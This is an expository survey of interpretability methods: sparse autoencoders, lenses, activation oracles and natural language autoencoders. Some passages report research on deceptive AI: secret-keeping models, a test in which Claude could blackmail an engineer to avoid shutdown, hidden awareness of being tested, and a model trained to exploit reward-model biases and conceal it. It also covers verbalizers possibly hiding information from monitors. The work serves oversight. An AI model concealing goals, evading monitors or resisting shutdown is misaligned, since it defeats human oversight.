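Sparse autoencoders work in the other direction. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and one explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, with only a few in use at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It turns an activation h into a much longer list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation:

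z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary of directions, each of length 1, and σ sets weak or negative strengths to zero. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|.

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few features. Suppose the activation is (3, 4). With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the strengths are 3 and 4, and the second term is 7λ. If the dictionary also contains (0.6, 0.8), a single feature of strength 5 gives the same activation, and the second term is 5λ. Many recent versions, called TopK, drop the second term and keep only the k strongest features.

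The first sparse autoencoder studies, in 2023, found features for DNA sequences and legal terms in small language models, according to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). By 2024 researchers had applied the method to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

These dictionaries contain tens of thousands of features or more, so language models label them. One model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "percent symbols marking numerical values". A second model gets the description and some new passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. The description's score depends on how often those predictions are right.

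### Do the same features come back?

If a sparse autoencoder finds the concepts that a network uses, training a second one on the same data should find the same concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features one to one to maximize total similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. For a language model with 160 million parameters, 42% of features were shared, and for Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, 30% were. When they trained nine autoencoders on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

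Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One had the label "definite articles and other words commonly used in formal and legal language", which scored 0.91, but its nearest match in the other autoencoder was a vague feature for punctuation and short words. A single run therefore misses features that people would find meaningful. Autoencoders trained with the older penalty on Σ |zⱼ| agreed more than TopK ones. Longer training increased agreement, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a practical way to divide up the activations, not a list of what the model truly uses.

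Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features, and measured how often each feature reappeared across runs. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average rate was about 75%. That is much higher than 30%, though the dictionaries were smaller and the test compared only the decoder directions.

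The stable features, those that returned, also contributed most to the reconstruction. Because unstable features are active less often, the researchers deleted four of them for every stable one, yet deleting the unstable features still harmed the reconstruction far less. Labels referred to substrings for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones.

The unstable features also tended to fill the same region of activation space in every run. As in the rotation problem, the region is reproducible but the axes that the labels belong to are not. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest pooling several runs and keeping the features that recur, which produced more stable dictionaries that reconstructed the activations about as well.

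Features that appear every time might still be an incomplete or wrong set. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once and some much more common than others. They scored reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 0 for guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. Four types of autoencoder reached about 0.71, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the directions they found were the most common ones, so autoencoders may miss rarely used concepts, such as an intention to deceive.

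### Good labels for a random network

The scores for labels have a similar weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. In one variant, they kept the learned word vectors. They then trained sparse autoencoders on these randomized networks and had a language model label 100 features from each. In many settings, especially with the larger models, these labels scored about as well as labels for features from the trained networks.

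The labels did predict when the features were active. When the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, scores fell to near chance. A random network probably preserves much of the structure of its input, so a feature can respond reliably to a particular word. A label naming that word is then correct, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned.

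Heap and colleagues don't conclude that all features are like this. Features in the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of words at later layers, a difference the usual scores don't capture.

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the language model intact and made the autoencoder partly random. In one version, the dictionary's directions stayed fixed at their random starting values. In another, training could turn each direction only until its cosine with the starting direction fell to 0.8. In a third, random weights determined which inputs activated each feature. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for labels, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a few features were used to predict a known concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 when features were used to edit a fact in the model.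 A cosine of 0.8 still allows a turn of 37 degrees, so training could have shaped some of these directions. But the gaps are small enough that a good score is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own concepts.

A plain probe is the obvious alternative to a sparse autoencoder when researchers already know the concept and have labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders have a poor record in such cases. Korznikov and colleagues cite studies in which these autoencoders transferred poorly to new tasks or did worse than other methods in applications. In one of these studies, AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering language models, even simple baselines outperformed them.

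Their defenders mostly value them for discovery. According to *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic's researchers start from transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly and look for the features active in them. They have found features for distress and for awareness of being tested, which can then serve as probes on other transcripts. Training a probe directly would have required someone to think of those concepts first.

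A short transcript can activate thousands to millions of features, many of which concern syntax or particular words. Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme therefore averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. A language model judge chose the resulting features over ordinary ones as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. They were worse for picking out one turn from ten, with 74% accuracy against 95%, because ordinary features often contain the exact words used.

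### Does the network use the feature?

A label such as "active when the answer is Mary" describes when a feature is active, but readers easily take it to mean that the network uses the feature to answer "Mary". *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested whether GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, uses such features in this way. Given a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A sparse autoencoder extracted features that responded very strongly to one name and hardly at all to others.

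Before any change, the right name's score was on average 3.73 higher than the wrong one's. Deleting a name's feature lowered that name's lead by 0.7, so the feature had the effect its label suggests. But deleting fifteen of these features at once still left the model correct on 98% of prompts. The fifteen together explained only 31% of the variance in the activation, so the rest of the activation may well have encoded the names too. The most selective features tended to have the weakest effects (a correlation of −0.56). This is a problem because researchers usually choose features for their selectivity. When Munigety changed the test sentences, some features stayed active in the same pattern but had much less influence on the answer.

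The evidence comes from one task in a small, old model, and other parts of the model may have compensated for the deleted features. Still, it shows that a label can be right about when a feature is active but mostly wrong about how much the feature matters. Such a label may be good enough for monitoring, since a feature that reliably accompanies deception helps detect it even if the feature doesn't cause it. But a developer who wants to remove the deception by deleting the feature needs the feature to be a cause.

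### Concepts that nobody has named

Both approaches fail if the network uses a concept that people have no word for. A researcher can't collect examples of it, and a labelling model will describe it with the nearest familiar idea. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised Lee and the commentators.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts in chess and then tried to teach them to people. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the line that it preferred and some lines that it rejected. They then looked for the sparsest vector v satisfying

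v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ is the network's activation after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of a rejected one. Such a vector represents something that the preferred plan has more of throughout.

Most of these vectors were not useful, so the researchers filtered them. For each vector, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating its concept. They trained this earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only vectors that activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct better than activations from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

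Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles that illustrated three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
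| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the four players' scores rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. All four players studied the concept puzzles, so no comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games instead. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. They think this is less likely for players who routinely search for such moves, and they call the study a proof of concept.

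One puzzle shows why naming a model's concepts is hard. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move in front of the enemy king, then retreated to the same square. The pawn move left a weakness that made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. Chess players have words for every part of this plan. But the researchers could describe what it shared with the concept's other puzzles only as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, which is too vague for anyone to find the right move from.

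### New words or old ones?

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining words for such concepts, and also for machine concepts that merely resemble ours. If researchers call a unit the "sentiment neuron", they will tend to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. With a new name, they are more likely to remember that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one.

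Researchers can create a word for a model's concept by adding a new entry to the model's vocabulary and training only the vector for that entry. The training data consist of requests that contain the word, each paired with a reply that fits the intended meaning and one that doesn't. In one experiment, the model rated its own replies, and the word was trained to mean the kind of reply it rated highly. When asked for "extremely good" replies in this new sense, the model produced replies with an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. The latter included a refusal to give a recipe for tiramisu, although the training data had never combined the word with "not". People could thus learn something about the model's standards by using the word in ordinary sentences.

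Opponents reply that existing words are enough, because people usually explain a new idea by combining old ones, and we can't understand what we can't describe. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description may always be possible. But someone who had to describe a house instead of naming it would find it hard to talk about houses, and could never form a word like "houseboat".

Later experiments support both sides. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers. On average, using the word moved the model's replies 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to the training examples. They then asked the model what each word meant and had a second model condense its answers into a description. Replacing the word with this description moved the replies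 83% of the way, so ordinary language worked nearly as well. The best single synonym moved them 39% of the way.

These seven concepts already had ordinary names, so they are an easy test for existing language. A harder test used the concept "replies that a stronger model would consider more probable". Using the new word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for giving the model five examples. One can state this concept in a sentence, but reading that sentence isn't enough to know how to write such a reply.

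Existing words can also mislead. For a coined word that meant "in a single sentence", the model gave the seemingly wrong synonym "lack". Yet asking the same model for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and in a different model the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. "Lack" apparently works as a request for brevity in both models, though no human reader would take it that way. A plain English description that is accurate for a model can therefore mislead a person, and testing it on a model would not reveal the error.

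The case for existing words seems stronger for the simplest questions of oversight. The owner of the SmartVault wants to know whether the camera shows the real room, and can ask that without new vocabulary. Understanding how a theft would exploit an unknown property of transistors might require a new word, but the word would only give the owner a way to refer to the property. The owner would still have to learn what the word covers, probably from examples, as the grandmasters did, and few overseers will know their field as well as a world champion knows chess.

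## Can activations be turned directly into sentences?

Concept vectors and sparse autoencoders produce directions, and someone still has to work out what each direction means. Other methods turn an activation directly into words. The simplest give a ranked list of single words, while more ambitious ones train a language model to write sentences about another model's activations.

### One word at a time

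A language model converts its last activation into words by scoring it against each token's output vector. The logit lens, which a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this final step to an activation from an earlier layer. If "rabbit" scores highest halfway through the network, the model may already be tending towards that word.

This works only if the earlier layer uses roughly the same coordinates as the last one. In the early layers it usually doesn't, and the top words are then gibberish. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers presented in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for the change of coordinates. For a single text, the Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in the activation at layer ℓ on the activation at the last layer. The researchers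 average it:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

taken over a thousand texts, all positions t in them, and all positions t′ from t onwards. Multiplying an activation h by J_ℓ gives an estimate of what it contributes to the last layer, now or later in the text, and the model's own final step turns the result into scores for words.

Ignoring a rescaling, a word with output vector w has the score w · (J_ℓ h). This equals (J_ℓᵀ w) · h, so each word has its own vector, J_ℓᵀ w, at every layer. For example, suppose activations have two coordinates, the output vector for "rabbit" is (0, 1), and the activation at a middle layer is (1, 0). The logit lens gives "rabbit" a score of 0. But if the later layers swap the two coordinates on average, J_ℓ h is (0, 1) and the score is 1. The vector for "rabbit" at the middle layer is therefore (1, 0).

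The averaging matters because an activation can affect the next words for reasons specific to one text. Averaging over a thousand texts leaves mostly a general tendency to bring up a word, so the method finds concepts that the model is disposed to mention even if it never does. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The lists from its middle layers included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the request nor the reply. For a model trained to write malicious code, the lists included "secretly" and "trick".

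The method covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Some positions in the text also have very erratic derivatives, which distort a plain average. In October 2026 Anthropic described a refinement, the J++ lens, that sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. These weights mostly discard the bad clusters. The J++ lens recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original method.

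The translation is also ambiguous, because a vocabulary has more words than an activation has dimensions, so many combinations of word vectors add up to the same activation. The researchers prefer combinations of few words, and they use the term "J-space" for the set of points that such combinations can reach. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, cautions that this space is at best a useful approximation to the one in which the model thinks.

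### Asking questions about an activation

A reader can't tell from a list containing "reward" and "bias" what the model has concluded about either. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them in ordinary language, which makes it a reporter in ARC's sense. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they want to study. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, then one placeholder for each activation, then a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

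The activations enter at the placeholders. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder after its second layer, and v is the activation from the model under study, the oracle continues with

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

Only the direction of v matters, because the formula rescales v to the length of h. For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (8, 6), their lengths are 5 and 10, so the formula halves v to (4, 3). The oracle adds this to h and continues from (7, 7).

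The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a conversation in which the model was instructed to play a part, such as what tone the assistant was taking. Others were yes-or-no questions about a passage, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the place where the activations came from, which needs no labels and can use any text. In all three, the right answer was available from text. The researchers hoped that the oracle would learn to read activations in general, including information that no text contains.

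The oracle was tested on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. Each of 20 models played a version of the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word such as "moon" without saying it. The oracle had never received activations from a fine-tuned model, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Other models followed an encoded instruction without revealing it, and on these the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. On one of the study's three kinds of secret, however, the oracle did worse than a prompting method that doesn't use activations and instead has the model complete a user's message that starts with "The secret is".

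Tests of this kind try to rule out text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and answers from that. Such an oracle would be much like ARC's human simulator, and an overseer who already has the text would gain nothing from it. Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the tastes of 100 fictional people, then gave the models only a name and asked the oracle for, say, that person's favourite food. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. This suggests that the oracles get some information that isn't in the text, but not much.

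### Oracles that guess

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that their oracles often give wrong answers without any sign of doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports that Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried the released oracles on safety tasks in March 2026 and found about half of the free-text answers too generic to check.

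Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, traced part of the problem to the training questions. Many were about details that the activations might not contain, and training on them teaches an oracle to guess. They replaced these with questions about the model's own written reasoning. Another language model split the reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second half that would be hard to answer from the text of the first half but might be answerable from the activations for that text. On their benchmark, where 0 is chance, this change raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Using several adjacent layers, more of the model's own text and a stronger injection raised it to 0.435. They call the gain in capability marginal but the gain in ease of use substantial. The improved oracles still hallucinate often.

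Some of the oracles' apparent failures came from how they were tested. On a sycophancy test, one oracle nearly always answered "no", so its accuracy was 50%, the same as chance. But it tended to give "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct, and its AUROC was 0.83. Oracles also did badly when they were given only the last activation before an event. When asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, an oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last fifty. The second score was higher than the original model's score on the same question, even though the original model had the full text.

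If an oracle is often wrong, its users need to know when to believe it. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of measuring confidence on the secret-word game, using four oracles that were right between 17% and 65% of the time. Asking the oracle to rate its own confidence was useless. For a model hiding the word "blue", one oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. Asking the question twenty times and measuring how often the most common answer appeared worked much better, giving 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Bauer and colleagues used the same idea as a filter. Without it, 46.6% of their oracle's answers were right. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but this discarded four-fifths of the cases.

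The best results came from giving the oracle all 20 candidate words and comparing the probability it assigned to each. This more than doubled one oracle's accuracy, apparently because generic words like "secret" compete with the real answer when the oracle responds in free text. An auditor seldom has a list of possible secrets, but the owner of the SmartVault has only two possibilities to compare, that the camera shows the real room or that it doesn't.

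Agreement between samples does not rule out an oracle that is consistently wrong, and Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found a way to produce one. They fine-tuned copies of an eight-billion-parameter model, each to hide one of five words, and trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. Unexpectedly, an oracle trained on the "leaf" model was especially bad at finding "leaf".

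| Oracle trained on activations from | Secret word named exactly |
|---|---|
| the original model | 94% |
| a model hiding a different word | 71% |
| a model hiding the same word | 35% |

These figures are for models that gave helpful hints and had been fine-tuned only on the game. When the models refused to discuss the secret, all the oracles did worse and their results were closer together. The blind spot depended on the oracle's training, not on the model it was reading. Given a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" model assigned a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon".

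The information had reached the oracle, since a linear probe on the oracle's own late activations could still pick out the hidden word far more often than chance, and undoing the oracle's training in some of its middle layers made the word more likely to appear in the answer. The oracle was often confident in a different word. A plausible explanation is that the hidden word left the same trace in every training example, whatever the question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The experiment covers five words and one model, but it gives a reason to train oracles on a model from before any suspect fine-tuning, as Karvonen and colleagues did.

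### From an activation to text and back

Oracles need training questions with known answers, but nobody knows the answers for most of what an activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the questions with a reconstruction test. If a description captures what is in an activation, a second model should be able to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

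A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation, with the activation itself in place of one token. It writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens, usually four or five short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads z, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its activation at the final token into a guess at the original. Writing AR for the reconstructor, the loss is

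L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²,

over many activations h and the explanations that the verbalizer writes for them. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), the same score as for sparse autoencoders. If guessing the average activation every time gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7.

Training from plain copies fails because the verbalizer has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The researchers begin instead with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features of each text that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The warm start gives an FVE of about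 0.3 to 0.4.

The next stage uses reinforcement learning, because the verbalizer's output is text, which cannot change by tiny amounts, so gradients cannot pass from the reconstructor's error back to the verbalizer. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and each gets a higher reward if it leads to a smaller reconstruction error. Training makes the better explanations more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. At the same time, the reconstructor trains on the explanations to reduce its own error. The FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps and reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the evaluated versions.

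The loss doesn't measure truth or readability, so the verbalizer could hide information in its choice of words. ARC raised this objection when entrants in its contest proposed a similar scheme. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while the FVE went up. To check for a hidden code in the later versions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs, or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information doesn't depend on exact wording.

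As the FVE rose, the explanations also became more informative on tests where the researchers knew what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Some gains were small. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% over all of reinforcement learning.

### What the explanations showed about Claude

The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The explanation of the model's activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this reflected a plan, they edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the reconstructor on both versions and added the difference between the two resulting activations to the model's real activation at the line break.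 The second line then often ended in "mouse" or "house".

This worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Replacing the activation entirely with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a different layer. The edit may also have only made the word "mouse" more likely in general. A second experiment avoids that objection. The researchers asked for an odd number, but a formula in the instructions rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token and added the resulting difference to that token's activation. The model then chose odd numbers much more often, even though the edited text didn't mention a number. The set-up was fragile, and the original behaviour didn't recur when they tried it through Anthropic's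 public interface.

NLAs have also helped researchers find the cause of a fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such case, the explanations referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and it seemed fixed on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, then searched the training data and found such examples. This is strong evidence that the explanations were largely right, because the malformed data exists independently of the NLA.

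Anthropic has used NLAs most to study whether a model suspects it is being tested, which nobody can check directly. In one safety test, Claude can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In a transcript where it declined and voiced no suspicion, an NLA explanation included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic then sampled 50 random tokens from each of many transcripts and counted the model as aware of a test if any of the 50 explanations clearly referred to one. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, by this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware in 16% of cases on a test of destructive actions while coding, though it never said so, and on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The figure for real conversations was under 1%.

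No one can compare these percentages with what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether they change in the expected direction. Rewriting test questions to look like ordinary requests lowered the percentage or left it unchanged on all eleven tests. Pushing the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested raised or lowered the percentage. The exact percentage means little because it depends on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected less awareness than the model openly stated, because the random tokens mostly missed the short passage where the model stated it.

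### A hidden motive

The most demanding trial was an auditing game in which an AI agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of strange habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. The model had learned from fabricated documents about an Oxford study that the reward models used in training have certain biases, and further training had taught it to exploit those biases and conceal that it was doing so. The agent won only if it found this common cause, rather than just listing the habits.

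Agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders found features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of a biased reward model. The NLA's explanations sometimes named the Oxford study, although the NLA was not trained on the fabricated documents.

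It is less clear that the NLA read the name from the activations. Its verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it might have supplied the name from what its own weights encoded about the Oxford study, after only a faint hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn more generally that a verbalizer could infer more than an activation contains. The source of the name hardly matters to an auditor who only wants a lead, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who took the explanation as a record of what the model was thinking at that moment.

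The result also depended on the layer. The successful NLA was trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint. Another was trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, and its explanations mentioned particular habits but not reward models. When agents could search the documents from the model's first stage of training, they found the Oxford study almost at once by searching for "reward model". In that case, the NLA gave them no added advantage.

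### Invented details

Explanations often contain statements about the text that are plainly false. One explanation for the rabbit couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. To see which statements to trust, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split explanations into claims and check each against the text.

Claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about specific details, such as alleged quotations. Most false claims were related to the subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a Joseon dynasty chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that also appeared in the explanations of nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed about level throughout training, even as the FVE rose.

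Better reconstruction therefore doesn't make explanations more accurate. Deleting a true claim from one increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false claim, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Deleting a false claim on a related subject also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. The wrong chronicle title may still indicate that the passage concerns Korean history, so getting the title right would do little to reduce the error. A paraphrase would keep the wrong title too, which limits what the paraphrasing test can rule out.

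The researchers advise reading explanations for their themes, giving more weight to what recurs across tokens, and confirming anything important by another method. In one case, a rigged calculator gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492 for a sum, but the model reported 491 without comment. The explanations suggested that it had computed 491 before calling the tool, and a separate method that traces the influence of sparse autoencoder features supported this. The word "deception" also appeared in the explanations, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

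The error rates are for claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about the model's reasoning might be wrong more or less often. An NLA has one advantage over an oracle, because a question like "Does the model think the user is Russian?" suggests an answer, while an NLA that mentions Russian does so without that cue. But some information may be impossible for the model to put into words. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

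NLAs also require a lot of computation. Training one for an open model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and explaining each activation takes hundreds of tokens. Running an NLA on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, and many AI agent transcripts are longer.

Demand for such tools is growing anyway, because models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what they compute. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also notes that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra is similarly harder to monitor through its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full account of how networks compute. Lindsey writes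 in December 2026 that the team has shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

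## Do separately trained models come to represent the world alike?

Developers have to train a new natural language autoencoder for every model. If separately trained models represented the world in the same way, a translation found for one could work for the others. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are already converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same event, and a good enough model of either should recover something of the event.

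Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that solved more of 19 test tasks represented images more similarly to one another. They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of the vision models, including vision models trained without captions.

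"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why separately trained models might come to represent the world alike. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so broader training leaves fewer options. Larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to be able to learn the best representation. Training also favours simple solutions, and if this bias grows with size, large networks should be less likely to settle on different complicated ones.

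### Two ways to measure likeness

Two networks may have different numbers of coordinates, in no common order, so researchers compare tables of similarities instead. They run n inputs through a model and take the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs. Rotating all the activations leaves this table unchanged. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), where "alignment" just means similarity, first shifts each table so that its rows and columns average zero. If K and L are the shifted tables for the two models,

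CKA = Σ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all pairs i and j. The score is 1 if the tables are the same up to a constant factor. Neuroscientists use a close relative, representational similarity analysis.

The mutual nearest neighbours measure depends only on which inputs are closest, not on their exact distances. For each input, one lists the k inputs with the closest activations in each model and takes the share that appears on both lists. The score is the average of these shares over all inputs.

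Suppose k is 1 and there are four captioned pictures, of a cat, a tiger, a zebra and a horse. In the vision model, which relies largely on stripes, the tiger and the zebra are each other's nearest neighbours, the cat's nearest neighbour is the tiger, and the horse's is the zebra. In the language model, the cat and the tiger are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the zebra and the horse. The nearest neighbour is the same in both models for the cat and the horse but not for the tiger or the zebra, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. Random choices would score 1/3 on average, because each picture has three possible neighbours.

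Huh and colleagues used this measure with k = 10. CKA had shown only a very weak trend, and they reasoned that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Their highest score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, compared with 0.01 expected by chance. At 0.16, the two models share on average fewer than two of an input's ten nearest neighbours. They leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

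### Correcting for chance

Unrelated representations can get high CKA scores. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the only large entries in the table are on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself. Two such tables look alike whatever the models have learned. For n inputs and random activations of width d, the expected score is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.2 for a width of 256 and 0.89 for a width of 8,192. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the baseline, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that greater width can still inflate the score. The mutual nearest-neighbour score, which compares each input's k nearest neighbours, has a chance level of k/(n − 1) at any width.

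The choice of layers inflates scores further. Researchers don't know in advance which layer of a vision model corresponds to which layer of a language model, so they usually compare every pair and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 and 24 layers have 288 pairs, and two with 24 and 48 layers have 1,152. The highest of 1,152 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 288. More capable models are often both wider and deeper, so their scores could rise even if their representations had nothing in common.

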